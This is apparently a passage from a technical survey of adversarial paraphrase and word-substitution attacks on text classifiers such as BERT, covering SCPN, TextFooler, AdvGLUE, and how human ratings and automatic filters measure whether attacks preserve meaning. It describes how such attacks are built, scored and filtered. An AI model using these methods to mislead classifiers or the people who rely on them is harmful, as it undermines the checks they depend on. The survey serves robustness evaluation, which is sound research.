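A paraphrase with a good rating may still change the label in an entailment test. For example, SynPG rewrote "she doesn't keep pictures from her childhood" with "perhaps" at the beginning, and Huang and Chang present this among outputs that mostly have similar meanings to their originals. The original entails "she keeps no childhood pictures", but the version with "perhaps" does not.

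### Labelling the adversarial examples

To measure validity, Iyyer and colleagues took 100 random adversarial examples from each system and had three workers choose the correct label for each one. This way, they didn't have to decide what counts as a paraphrase. The table gives the results.

| Dataset | SCPN | NMT-BT |
|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 77.1% | 68.1% |
| SICK (entailment) | 77.7% | 81.0% |

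The SCPN figures are almost identical for the two tasks, but a score of 77% is further above chance on SICK than on SST. A worker guessing at random would match the original label a third of the time on SICK, which has three labels, and half the time on SST, which has two.

Iyyer and colleagues point out that SCPN's adversarial examples were valid more often than NMT-BT's on SST. The gap is 9 points, which may be due to chance. Assuming 100 examples for each figure, the margin of error on the gap is between about 7 points, if the three workers' judgments were independent, and 12 points, if they always agreed. On SICK, NMT-BT's examples were valid more often by 3.3 points, which is well within the margin on either assumption.

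A more serious problem is that Iyyer and colleagues report no control. They do not say how often workers rejected the dataset's label for the original, unaltered sentences. Suppose workers match that label on 90% of unaltered reviews, and also label 90% of reversed reviews correctly. If v is the share of adversarial examples that really keep their label, the expected result is

0.9 × v + 0.1 × (1 − v)

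Setting this equal to 0.771 gives v = 0.84. On that assumption, the label had changed in 16% of SCPN's sentiment examples, not 23%. If workers were right 95% of the time, the figure would be 20%.

An error rate of 5% or 10% is realistic. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a later benchmark, tested workers on 20 unaltered examples and accepted those who got at least 85% right, so a worker could pass while disagreeing with three of the 20 labels.

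Validity also depends on which paraphrases the workers see. In this study they saw only those that had changed the classifier's prediction, and a paraphrase that reverses the sentiment is more likely to do that than a faithful one. For example, if ten of 100 paraphrases reverse the sentiment, a fairly good classifier might change its answer on eight of those ten, correctly, and on nine of the other 90, incorrectly. All 17 would count as adversarial examples, but eight would be invalid, so validity would be 53% even though 90% of the paraphrases kept their label.

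This effect is stronger for better classifiers. If the classifier in the example made only three errors on the ninety faithful paraphrases, validity would fall to 3 in 11, or 27%, with the same paraphrases. Validity therefore depends on the classifier as well as on SCPN, and the 77% measured against an LSTM from 2018 is unlikely to hold against a stronger classifier.

The workers in this study chose labels but did not rate grammar. The grammar ratings come from ParaNMT-50M, so they do not show how many of the altered film reviews and photo descriptions were ungrammatical. One of the published adversarial reviews describes characters "built from memory to backstory". The original wording, "from figure to backstory", is hardly clearer. The sentiment stays the same because the altered sentence still calls the characters interesting.

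### Correcting the broken rate

One correction is to multiply the broken rate by the validity, which gives an estimate of the share of held-out examples that the attack breaks with a paraphrase that keeps the label.

| Dataset and system | Broken rate | Validity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32.2% |
| SST, NMT-BT | 20.2% | 68.1% | 13.8% |
| SICK, SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 26.3% |
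| SICK, NMT-BT | 20.4% | 81.0% | 16.5% |

The correction lowers all four rates but does not much change how the systems compare. SCPN still breaks more than twice as many SST examples as NMT-BT and about 1.6 times as many SICK examples.

The corrected rates are rough because validity is measured per paraphrase, while the broken rate is measured per sentence, and a sentence can have up to ten paraphrases. One valid adversarial example is enough to break a sentence. If a sentence has three successful paraphrases, each with an independent 77.1% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.229³, or about 99%. If every broken sentence were like this, the true rate for SCPN on SST would be about 41%, only slightly below the uncorrected figure.

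The correction can also be too small. For example, ten broken sentences might include five with nine successful paraphrases each, all valid, and five with one each, all invalid. A random sample of these 50 paraphrases would be about 90% valid, so the correction would count nine of the ten sentences as broken, although only five have a valid paraphrase that breaks them. This could happen if almost any rewording breaks some sentences, while others break only when the paraphrase changes the meaning.

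To get the right figure, workers would have to label every successful paraphrase of each sampled sentence, or at least the best one. A broken sentence would then count only if one of its paraphrases passed.

### Counting acceptable adversaries

Ribeiro and colleagues compared their program with human writers by having raters judge the best adversary for each sentence. Out of 300 comparisons (100 film-review sentences with three writers each), raters accepted the program's best candidate 78 times, a writer's own rewording 76 times and a writer's choice from the program's top five 99 times.

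These yields can't be converted into error rates because the published results combine two outcomes. In the other 222 comparisons, either the program found no adversary or the raters rejected the one it found. A low yield could mean that the classifier was robust or that the paraphrases were bad.

The yields give a rough lower limit on rejections. When a worker chose from the program's top five, the number of accepted adversaries rose by 21. In at least 21 comparisons, then, raters rejected the program's best-scoring adversary but accepted another. Since they accepted 78 of the program's first choices, they rejected at least 21% of them overall. The same calculation for the questions about pictures gives 20%. Both figures assume that people would rate the same sentence consistently.

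The 300 comparisons also contain less information than their number suggests, because the program had only one best candidate per sentence. Its 78 successes are 26 sentences, each counted three times. The margin of error on its 26% success rate is about nine points, so the program could be better or worse than the human writers despite their near tie.

The wording of the rating scale may have favoured the program. The scale ran from "completely unrelated" to "exactly the same meaning", and Morris and colleagues warn that raters may be lenient about small changes when asked about similarity. The program made much smaller changes than the human writers did.

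Ribeiro and colleagues also showed their 26 experts 20 replacement rules for each task and asked them to accept only those that preserved meaning. On average, the experts accepted 17.3 of the sentiment rules but only 8.7 of the rules for questions about pictures, although all of the rules had passed the automatic check for equivalence. One rejected rule replaced "are" with "is", producing questions such as "Where is the water bottles?"

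### Ratings of attacks on newer classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested SCPN against pretrained classifiers and had people check the results. They were building AdvGLUE, a benchmark made from attacks on the tasks in GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks include SST-2 (the two-label version of SST), MNLI, and RTE (an entailment dataset based on news and Wikipedia). The classifiers were BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and a combination of several RoBERTa models.

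After running an attack, Wang and colleagues filtered the examples in stages. They kept an example made to fool one classifier only if it also fooled the other two. For attacks that reword whole sentences, they then kept the examples most similar to the originals by an automatic measure. Finally, five trained workers labelled each remaining example, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label.

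The table shows the results for SCPN. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Task | Attack success | Success after filtering | Successful examples removed | Agreement before filtering | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 65.4% | 6.9% | 89.5% | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| MNLI | 87.7% | 6.8% | 92.3% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| RTE | 88.5% | 8.3% | 90.6% | 0.43 | 0.64 |

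These figures don't show that 90% of SCPN's adversarial examples are invalid, because a paraphrase that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can be valid and still be removed. Over all the attacks, the automatic stages removed 60–80% of the examples, mostly for failing to fool the other classifiers or for changing too many words. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of examples across attacks either change the meaning or mislead human annotators, but this doesn't match their own breakdown.

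Among the examples that reached the workers, about 30–40% failed because too few workers agreed on a label, and about 20–30% failed because the agreed label had changed. If both shares are of all the examples the workers saw, about 50–70% failed this stage. The share whose label changed is similar to the 23% that workers rejected in the SCPN study on SST, but it covers many kinds of attack, including deliberate misspellings.

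Some examples fail at this stage because the voting rule is strict. If each worker independently has a 77% chance of choosing the original label, the chance that at least four out of five choose it is 68%. Even at 90%, a plausible figure for unaltered sentences, about 8% of examples would fail. Validity measured by single judgments can therefore differ a lot from the pass rate under the four-out-of-five rule, even for the same sentences.

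Still, the agreement scores are a bad sign for SCPN. Every worker had shown that they could label normal examples, but their agreement on SCPN's output was only 0.29 for SST-2 and 0.24 for MNLI. Many of these sentences probably had no clear label, so the classifier's answers on them can't be counted as errors.

The same filtering removed a larger share of the successful examples from TextFooler, a popular attack that replaces words with synonyms, than from SCPN. On SST-2 it removed 90.6% of TextFooler's examples and 89.5% of SCPN's, and on MNLI it removed 97.6% and 92.3%. Morris and colleagues had earlier asked people to rate whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning. The average rating was 3.28 out of 5, below the 4 they require.

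Some bad examples survived even the human stage. Wang and colleagues print one from a task of judging whether two questions are equivalent. The original pair asked whether someone could learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and at 24, and was labeled "not equivalent". As printed, a syntactic attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions now concern the same age, so the classifier's new answer, "equivalent", looks correct, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Wang and colleagues do not say which of their three syntactic attacks produced it.

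In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) also attacked pretrained classifiers with SCPN, as a baseline for their own attack, which rewrites sentences in styles such as Shakespeare's or the Bible's. Their attack also derives from translation, because its paraphraser is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on back-translated text. They report that their attack was more valid than the baselines. They also counted grammatical errors automatically, and in attacks on BERT with SST-2, SCPN had an error score of 3.20 and the style attack 1.15.

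The gap suggests that SCPN's grammar is worse, but capitalization and punctuation could account for some of it. Film-review datasets are often in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, and Morris and colleagues warn that rule-based grammar checkers have trouble with such text. As with the human ratings, we need to know how many errors the originals contain to tell how many the paraphrasers added.

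The table lists what each study measured. It also includes the small human evaluation by Roth and colleagues.

| Study | Sentences | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyyer and colleagues, quality | Filtered paraphrases with a new structure | Ratings of "not a paraphrase" and "ungrammatical paraphrase" | SCPN 18.3% and 19.3%; NMT-BT 17.7% and 17.3% |
| Iyyer and colleagues, validity | Paraphrases that fooled an LSTM | Workers choosing the original label | SCPN 77.1% (SST) and 77.7% (SICK); NMT-BT 68.1% and 81.0% |
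| Ribeiro and colleagues | Film reviews under attack | Attempts that gave an adversary with an acceptable meaning | 26%, or 33% when workers chose from five candidates |
| Huang and Chang | Filtered paraphrases | Ratings of "not a paraphrase" and "ungrammatical paraphrase" | German back-translation 14.0% and 22.4%; SynPG 23.7% and 32.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | SCPN paraphrases that fooled BERT or RoBERTa | Examples that also fooled the other classifiers, were similar enough and kept their label by at least four votes in five | 10.5% (SST-2), 7.7% (MNLI), 9.4% (RTE) |
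| Qi and colleagues | SST-2 paraphrases used against BERT | Automatic grammar-error score | SCPN 3.20; style attack 1.15 |
| Roth and colleagues | Financial news paraphrases that fooled the classifier | Adversarial examples that kept the original label | 59% |

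## Why do these paraphrases fail?

Some bad paraphrases come from mistakes or ambiguities in the translated text. Others appear when a network has to fit a sentence into an unsuitable structure. An attack then raises the share of bad paraphrases because it keeps only those that change the classifier's prediction, and a paraphrase that changes the sentence's meaning is more likely to do that.

### Mistakes that begin in translation

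Pivoting can mix the senses of a phrase. For "at work", Bannard and Callison-Burch obtained "holding", "held" and "operate" as well as "employment" and "at the workplace", so "She is at work until six" could become "She is holding until six". These candidates came from word alignments that people had corrected by hand, so a better alignment program would not have removed them.

The same set of hand-aligned paraphrases includes "very unclear" for "crystal clear", which would turn praise for a crystal clear plot into a complaint. Bannard and Callison-Burch don't discuss this paraphrase, but a likely cause is a negative word left outside the aligned phrase. If a German sentence says something is "not clear" and the English version says "unclear", an alignment that links "unclear" only to the German word for "clear" makes opposites look like paraphrases.

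Translating whole sentences can also change their sentiment. *Is it Great or Terrible?* (2020), which deals with Arabic reviews, cites earlier studies in which sentiment after automatic translation matched people's labels only about 60% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors by the software that classified the translations. But translation does sometimes reverse sentiment. *Challenges in Translation of Emotions in Multilingual User-Generated Content* (2021) describes a tweet whose anger became joy.

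Paraphrases derived from translation seem especially likely to drop or change words that express certainty or doubt. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) reports that machine translation narrows the range of meanings in a text, particularly among such words, and that human translation does not. This fits two errors in the published paraphrases. ParaNet dropped "seemed" from the sentence about President Bush, and SCPN, which learned from machine translations, turned "you seem to be" into "you'll be".

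### Structures with no room for the content

SCPN also makes errors because it must fit each sentence into a requested structure, and some structures have no place for part of the content. The larger changes come from this requested structure. When Iyyer and colleagues trained a version without the target parse, its output was very similar to the input, often differing in only a few words.

One example is the sentence about Damian, whose criticism SCPN left out. SCPN included the clause "he told me" when given the full parse of an existing paraphrase, but omitted it when given only the template. Iyyer and colleagues explain that the template had too little detail for the parse generator to create a slot for the clause.

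A parser error can produce the wrong template. Iyyer and colleagues used a fast but less accurate parser because they had so many sentences to process, and they blame a parsing error for one faulty paraphrase. In the original sentence, a man called Grishanov thinks that Zacharias "didn't deserve to die" and is aware of the irony of his own situation. The paraphrase omits Grishanov and states that Zacharias did not deserve to die and that "he was aware of the great irony", where "he" now seems to be Zacharias. In an entailment test, the paraphrase entails "Zacharias did not deserve to die", while the original reports this only as Grishanov's opinion.

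A paraphrase can lose content even when nothing is wrong with the parse. In another example, a speaker asks for water, says that her lips are dry and promises to try to tell her listener something. The template had room for only two clauses, and the paraphrase, "give me some water, my lips are dry," left out the promise. Iyyer and colleagues rightly say that the template worked as well as the full parse here, but the paraphrase from the full parse left out the promise too.

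Other templates require something the original sentence doesn't contain. One called for a fragment beginning with an interjection, and SCPN turned the statement about Captain Picard helping the Borg into "oh, come on captain picard, the borg line for everything."

A favourable film review shows the effect on a classifier test most clearly. The original calls the film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style", with characters who seem "entirely convincing even when its script is not". SCPN was given a template with an adverb, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Its paraphrase begins "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style" and leaves out "moody", "heartbreaking", "entirely" and "even". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative. The new answer is probably wrong, because the paraphrase still praises the style and the characters, but the praise is weaker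 and the subject is now "he" instead of the film.

### How an attack selects the failures

In the earlier example of selection, unfaithful paraphrases changed the prediction eight times as often as faithful ones. A smaller gap can still greatly increase the share of unfaithful paraphrases among an attack's successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paraphraser writes 1,000 candidates and 180 of them are unfaithful. The classifier changes its prediction on 10% of the 820 faithful candidates and 40% of the unfaithful ones. The attack then succeeds with 82 faithful paraphrases and 72 unfaithful ones, so unfaithful paraphrases make up 18% of the candidates but 47% of the successes.

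Write b for the share of candidates that are bad, p for the share of sound candidates that change the prediction and q for the share of bad candidates that do. The share of bad paraphrases among the successes is

bq / (bq + (1 − b)p)

If p and q are equal, this is b, and the attack has no effect on quality. The larger q is relative to p, the more bad paraphrases accumulate. Paraphrases that reverse the sentiment raise q, and garbled ones may too, because they can confuse a classifier trained on normal sentences.

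The effect is hard to measure for SCPN because the figures come from different sentences and different questions. Workers rated 18.3% of its filtered output as not paraphrases, and 22.9% of judgments on its adversarial sentiment examples did not match the original label. With these figures, the formula implies that bad candidates change the prediction only 1.3 times as often as sound ones. The ratio is probably higher for outputs that change the sentiment label, because many outputs that are not paraphrases still keep it.

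Attacks that replace single words can find versions of a text that ordinary rewording would rarely produce. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) tested BERT on IMDB film reviews and considered, for each review, all the texts an attacker could reach by swapping words. Attacks found a text that fooled BERT for 89.9% of the reviews, yet for 90.66% of the reviews, BERT withstood random substitutions with a probability above 0.9. Most reviews therefore had a version that fooled BERT, but random substitution would seldom have produced it. A search thorough enough to find such versions will also find the rare substitutions that ruin the meaning.

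The best evidence that adversarial word substitutions change a text's meaning comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They had people judge individual word substitutions from four attack methods on BERT, then used a probabilistic analysis to extend those judgments to whole attacks. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. Many of the altered texts may still have kept the correct label.

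Roth and colleagues provide a comparison closer to paraphrasing. Only 59% of their trained paraphraser's adversarial examples kept the original label. Before training, all of the adversarial examples that the judges saw had kept it, although the success rate was about eight times lower. Those earlier examples had also been selected for changing the prediction. If a paraphraser almost never changes the label, b is close to zero and there are few label-changing paraphrases to select.

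The comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by training. It used 41 original sentences, but the untrained paraphraser fooled the classifier on only 18 of them. The judges also rated the trained paraphraser on the other 23, which were presumably harder to attack without changing the meaning. The three judges were co-authors of the paper, though they didn't know which system wrote each example.

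In this kind of training, the paraphraser itself learns whatever earns a reward. Roth and colleagues list some of the resulting paraphrases of the review "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". One omitted "fails to", which turned the criticism into praise. Another stopped after "well-intentioned", which left only the compliments. A third, "safe conduct ambitious well-intentioned bull's-eye", was ungrammatical.

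### Near-paraphrases in PPDB

Some phrase pairs are neither equivalent nor plainly wrong. In *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, Pavlick, Bos and colleagues (2015) classified PPDB pairs by the logical relation between the two phrases. They used phrases of up to three words, pairing one from the first sentence of a SICK example with one from the second. Five workers labelled each pair, and the majority determined the final label. The shares below are for pairs from the SICK test sentences.

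| Relation | Share of pairs | Examples from PPDB |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 8% | distant / remote, look at / watch |
| One entails the other | 26% | little girl / girl, heroin / drug |
| Exclusion | 7% | nobody / someone, close / open |
| Related in some other way | 19% | swim / water, husband / marry |
| Unrelated | 39% | car / family, girl / play |

These shares do not describe the whole database. Equivalence is the most common relation in S, the smallest size of PPDB, while most pairs in XXXL are unrelated or only loosely related.

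According to Pavlick, Bos and colleagues, the unrelated pairs come from misalignments and from foreign words with several meanings. Pairs like "little girl" and "girl" can arise when a translator writes "the girl" where the original has "the little girl", because the reader already knows which girl it is. The two phrases refer to the same person in that text, but they are not interchangeable elsewhere.

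Translation statistics do little to separate these pairs from true equivalents. When Pavlick, Bos and colleagues trained a program to recognize how two phrases are related using only scores derived from translation, it correctly identified 5% of the pairs in which one phrase entails the other. It classified 27% of them as equivalent and 54% as related in some other way.

### How a substitution changes an entailment label

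Replacing "little girl" with "girl" preserves the label in some positions but not in others. In an entailment pair, sentence A is the premise and sentence B is the hypothesis. In each of these invented pairs, the premise entails the hypothesis as long as the bracketed word is present. The last column gives the correct label without that word.

| Sentence changed | Premise | Hypothesis | New label |
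|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | A (little) girl is running. | A small child is running. | neutral |
| Hypothesis | A little girl is running in a park. | A (little) girl is running. | entailment |
| Premise, negated | No (little) girl is running. | No little girl is running in a park. | entailment |
| Hypothesis, negated | No little girl is running. | No (little) girl is running in a park. | neutral |

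Deleting "little" from an ordinary statement about a little girl weakens the claim, because the girl could now be any age. After "no", the same deletion strengthens the claim, because it also rules out older girls. Pavlick and Callison-Burch (2016), in *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, give the same contrast with a brown dog. A sentence about a brown dog normally entails the same sentence without "brown", but "no brown dog" does not entail "no dog".

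The earlier rules cover rewording the premise, and the next table adds rules for rewording the hypothesis. The table assumes that the new sentence doesn't contradict itself.

| Effect of the rewording | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise claims less | may become neutral | may become neutral | stays |
| Premise claims more | stays | stays | may become either of the others |
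| Hypothesis claims less | stays | may become either of the others | may become entailment |
| Hypothesis claims more | may become either of the others | stays | may become contradiction |

Just 8% of the PPDB pairs from SICK were equivalent, and therefore safe in every position.

Exclusion pairs can do more damage. In one SICK example, "Someone is playing a piano" contradicts "There is no one playing a piano". Replacing "someone" with "nobody" in the premise makes it entail the hypothesis, so a classifier that changes its answer from "contradiction" to "entailment" is correct.

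Deleting an adjective can produce a sentence that the original does not entail. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) points out that "The alleged thief was arrested" does not entail "The thief was arrested". Pavlick and Callison-Burch note that a former senator is not a senator. Dropping "former" from a premise could therefore turn an entailment into a contradiction.

### Why rewording only the premise is risky

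Iyyer and colleagues reworded only the premises of SICK pairs, so when SCPN drops a clause or an adjective, the premise usually becomes weaker. A weaker premise may no longer entail or contradict the hypothesis. About 29% of SICK pairs are labeled entailment and 15% contradiction, so dropped content could make the labels wrong for up to 44% of the pairs.

A paraphrase can change the correct label by leaving out a detail. For example, "The man is standing in the water at the base of a waterfall" entails "A man is near a waterfall". If a paraphrase of the first sentence leaves out the waterfall, the correct label changes from entailment to neutral.

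Whether dropping a word changes the meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. Pavlick and Callison-Burch took 500 adjective-noun combinations, such as "financial system", and found news sentences that contained them. People often judged that a sentence still implied the adjective after it was removed. In a sentence about investor confidence, "the system" is clearly the financial one. Adjectives were less predictable in sentences where the writer had used the noun alone.

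In a larger test, Pavlick and Callison-Burch added adjectives to sentences that lacked them. In image captions, the vast majority of the adjectives added information that the noun did not imply, while in internet forum posts 36% added nothing. SICK's sentences are similar to captions, so dropping an adjective from one of them is more likely to lose information than dropping one from a forum post.

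Making the same replacement in both sentences can reduce the risk. *MERGE* (2025) includes a pair in which one sentence describes a man holding up meat in "a commercial kitchen" and the other describes a woman doing so. Replacing "commercial" with "detached" in both changes the description of the kitchen, but the sentences still contradict each other about who is holding the meat. The new pair scored 5 for fluency and 5 for keeping the label. But using the same word in both sentences doesn't help if it doesn't fit. Replacing "climbing" with "produced" gave "Two workers are produced a building", and that pair scored 1 on both measures.

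Another approach is to leave the context alone, reword the other sentence and check the label directly. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) used this approach to collect paraphrases from crowd workers for related reasoning tasks. In one item, a man stands at a grocery store checkout, and the question is whether he is smiling. The statement that he "got a discount" makes this more likely. A worker changed it to say that he saved 10% with a coupon, which adds details but supports the same conclusion. An equivalence test would reject this paraphrase, even though it keeps the correct label.

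### Weakened sentiment and disputed labels

Many changes of fact leave a review's sentiment label the same, but changes in how strongly it praises or criticizes can alter the label. Suppose readers score reviews from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), with the boundary at 0. If a paraphrase drops a compliment and so lowers the score by 0.3, a review that scored 0.7 is still positive, but one that scored 0.2 becomes slightly negative. A review near the readers' boundary is probably also near the classifier's, so slightly weaker praise is enough to change the prediction. Attacks will therefore tend to select these borderline cases.

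The trained paraphraser of Roth and colleagues often softened criticism. One original review says that a film "suffers from unlikable characters and a self-conscious sense of its own quirky hipness". Some paraphrases end with "but there is something", which hints at an unnamed merit. Others say that unlikable characters "may even have" a self-conscious hipness, which sounds more like speculation than criticism. Both kinds are still more negative than positive, but a reader might hesitate over them.

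A neutral label adds another boundary that a paraphrase can cross, besides the one between positive and negative. In financial news, Roth and colleagues changed a classifier's answer from negative to neutral by rewriting "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million" to say that sales "were limited to" the lower figure. The new verb is milder, but the numbers still show a fall, so "negative" remains the better answer. The dataset also included some borderline originals, because Roth and colleagues used a version that required only half of the annotators to agree on a label.

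*TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, suggests that sentiment is easier to disturb than some other labels. Workers rated randomly chosen adversarial examples without seeing the originals. Between 48.3% and 52.4% of the examples from sentiment datasets kept their label, compared with 80.7% to 81.3% of those from datasets of abusive comments. A median rating of 3, the midpoint between positive and negative, counted as a failure for sentiment, so the failures include reviews that became neutral or unclear as well as those that reversed. One possible reason is that a comment remains abusive if one insult survives, whereas a review's sentiment depends on the balance between praise and criticism.

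*What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) notes that people also disagree about what counts as a paraphrase, even with detailed instructions. It adds that researchers have linked disagreement in entailment tasks to pairs with more than one plausible label. Part of the difficulty is that studies define entailment differently. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) instructed annotators to choose entailment only if the hypothesis was "definitely true given the premise". Pavlick and Callison-Burch describe a looser standard, under which a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. By that standard, having a baby usually entails having a little baby.

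Some SICK labels depend on the looser standard. One pair has the premise that a couple of white dogs are running along a beach and the hypothesis that two dogs are playing there. The official label is entailment, but Pavlick and Callison-Burch point out that the dogs might be running from a bear. A strict judge would label the pair neutral with either the original premise or a paraphrase of it, so even a perfect paraphrase would lower the measured validity.

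## Can automatic checks remove the failures, and at what cost?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most attacks rely on automatic checks to reject bad paraphrases. A check scores each paraphrase, and the attacker discards those on the wrong side of a threshold. The scores measure properties that good paraphrases usually have, such as fluent English or words shared with the original. Most checks don't test whether the correct label has changed.

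A check can also reject faithful paraphrases. In the earlier invented example, an attack succeeded with 82 faithful paraphrases and 72 unfaithful ones. A check that rejected 20% of the faithful paraphrases and 80% of the unfaithful ones would leave about 66 faithful and 14 unfaithful. The unfaithful share would fall from 47% to 18%, but the tester would lose about 16 faithful paraphrases.

### What each check measures and misses

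N-gram overlap counts the short word sequences that two sentences share. "The film is worth seeing" contains four pairs of neighbouring words, and three of them also appear in "The film is not worth seeing", an overlap of 75%. "You should go and watch this movie" is a fair paraphrase but shares none of the four. A minimum overlap of 50% would therefore keep the reversal and reject the paraphrase. Morris and colleagues note that overlap measures take little computation and work well for assessing machine translation, but match human judgments of meaning less closely than sentence encoders do.

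A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a vector, so a program can compare two sentences by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Researchers test encoders on sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. On one standard set, scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, correlate at 0.782 with the human ratings. A version of BERT adapted to the task reaches 0.865.

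Encoders still miss some changes to negation. One film review in the tests by Morris and colleagues reads "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and the result passed its similarity check. BERT's prediction changed from negative with 83.9% confidence to positive with 99.8%. The new label is at least partly justified, since the altered review no longer denies that the film is memorable. In another review, TextFooler replaced "impossible" with "conceivable".

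A simplified calculation shows how a similarity check can miss a single changed word. Suppose an encoder adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, and these vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to each other. If two sentences each have n distinct words and differ in only one, their cosine similarity is (n − 1)/n, whatever the new word means. This is 0.80 for five words, 0.95 for 20 and 0.995 for 200. Real encoders are more sensitive to meaning, but one changed word will still tend to matter less in a longer text.

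Ribeiro and colleagues chose translation probability instead, partly because encoder scores don't explicitly penalize unnatural sentences. A translation model's probabilities reflect both how normal the English is and which phrases correspond. But they found that their score favours common words and penalizes preposition errors too little. It accepted a rule that deletes "on" after a verb, which turned "What are the planes parked on?" into "What are the planes parked?" Translation models also tend to keep a sentence's structure, so the score may be too low for a sound paraphrase that rearranges the clauses.

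Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n words, it is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ_t log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}))

and a lower value means more predictable text. If every word has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If one word in a ten-word sentence instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to about 251. The same word in a text of 100 words raises it only to about 110. Perplexity also takes no account of the original, so a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning passes.

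A rule-based grammar checker such as LanguageTool applies thousands of handwritten rules. Running it on both the original and the paraphrase can show which errors are new. It finds only errors that its rules cover, and it does not compare meanings. For example, TextFooler replaced "Great character interaction" with "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but grammatical.

Two-way entailment uses a classifier to test whether the original and the paraphrase entail each other. If they do, they make the same claims. This test catches dropped content, since the longer sentence about the waterfall entails "The man is standing in the water", but not the reverse. The trained paraphraser of Roth and colleagues had to pass a weaker check, which rejected only probable contradictions and would not catch this omission.

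Two-way entailment relies on the same kind of classifier that many of these attacks are designed to test. If unusual syntax confuses both the entailment classifier and the one being tested, the check will reject sound paraphrases that expose a real error. Like any test of equivalence, it is also stricter than a sentiment test needs.

### Setting the thresholds by human judgment

Morris and colleagues measured what happens to two synonym-replacement attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, when the checks are strict enough to satisfy people. TextFooler replaces the most influential words first, while GeneticAttack keeps a pool of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the best ones.

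TextFooler and GeneticAttack already had checks for meaning, but the checks were too loose. On a 5-point scale for preserving meaning, TextFooler's outputs had an average rating of 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. LanguageTool found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

Many of these were errors that people seldom make. For example, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". Across 3,115 examples from the two attacks, LanguageTool found "a" before a plural word 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts.

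To find better thresholds, Morris and colleagues first asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors, which came from a set designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Based on this comparison, they set a minimum similarity of 0.90 for each replacement, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler.

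Morris's team then generated altered texts with minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 examples at every setting, and 0.98 was the value at which they agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. The team built both thresholds into TextFooler, added LanguageTool to reject new grammatical errors, and called the result TFAdjusted.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against BERT. The last three columns show the results after Morris and colleagues removed one of the three checks from TFAdjusted.

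| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

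The stricter checks raised the average rating for meaning from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on Rotten Tomatoes. An average just above 4 can still include many examples rated below 4. Morris and colleagues collected no ratings for SNLI and MNLI, where small shifts in meaning are more likely to change the label.

People also found TFAdjusted's changes harder to spot than TextFooler's. When asked whether a Rotten Tomatoes review was real or altered by a computer, they were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TFAdjusted. Guessing would give 50%.

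Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the changes preserve meaning and grammar. The low success rates measure that robustness only approximately. Strict thresholds also reject some good replacements, so a perfect check might let more attacks through. But some of the remaining examples may have a different correct label from the original, which would make the reported success rates too high.

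The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack on IMDB was as successful as the original TextFooler, even though the altered reviews still had to pass the sentence threshold of 0.98. On Rotten Tomatoes, where the texts average about 20 words, the sentence threshold and grammar checker still reduced the success rate from 86.6% to 52.9%. This fits the calculation above, in which changing one word affects similarity less in longer texts.

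Full paraphrases may therefore be harder to filter in the same way. The word threshold compares a word with its replacement, but a sentence that SCPN has rearranged may have no such pairs. The tester then has to rely on sentence-level checks, which were less effective here. The sentence-level threshold of 0.98 may not suit paraphrases, because Morris's team chose it for texts that differed from the originals by a few words. A faithful paraphrase with a new structure might score lower. Morris's team leaves open how robust BERT is to paraphrase attacks that rigorously preserve meaning and grammar.

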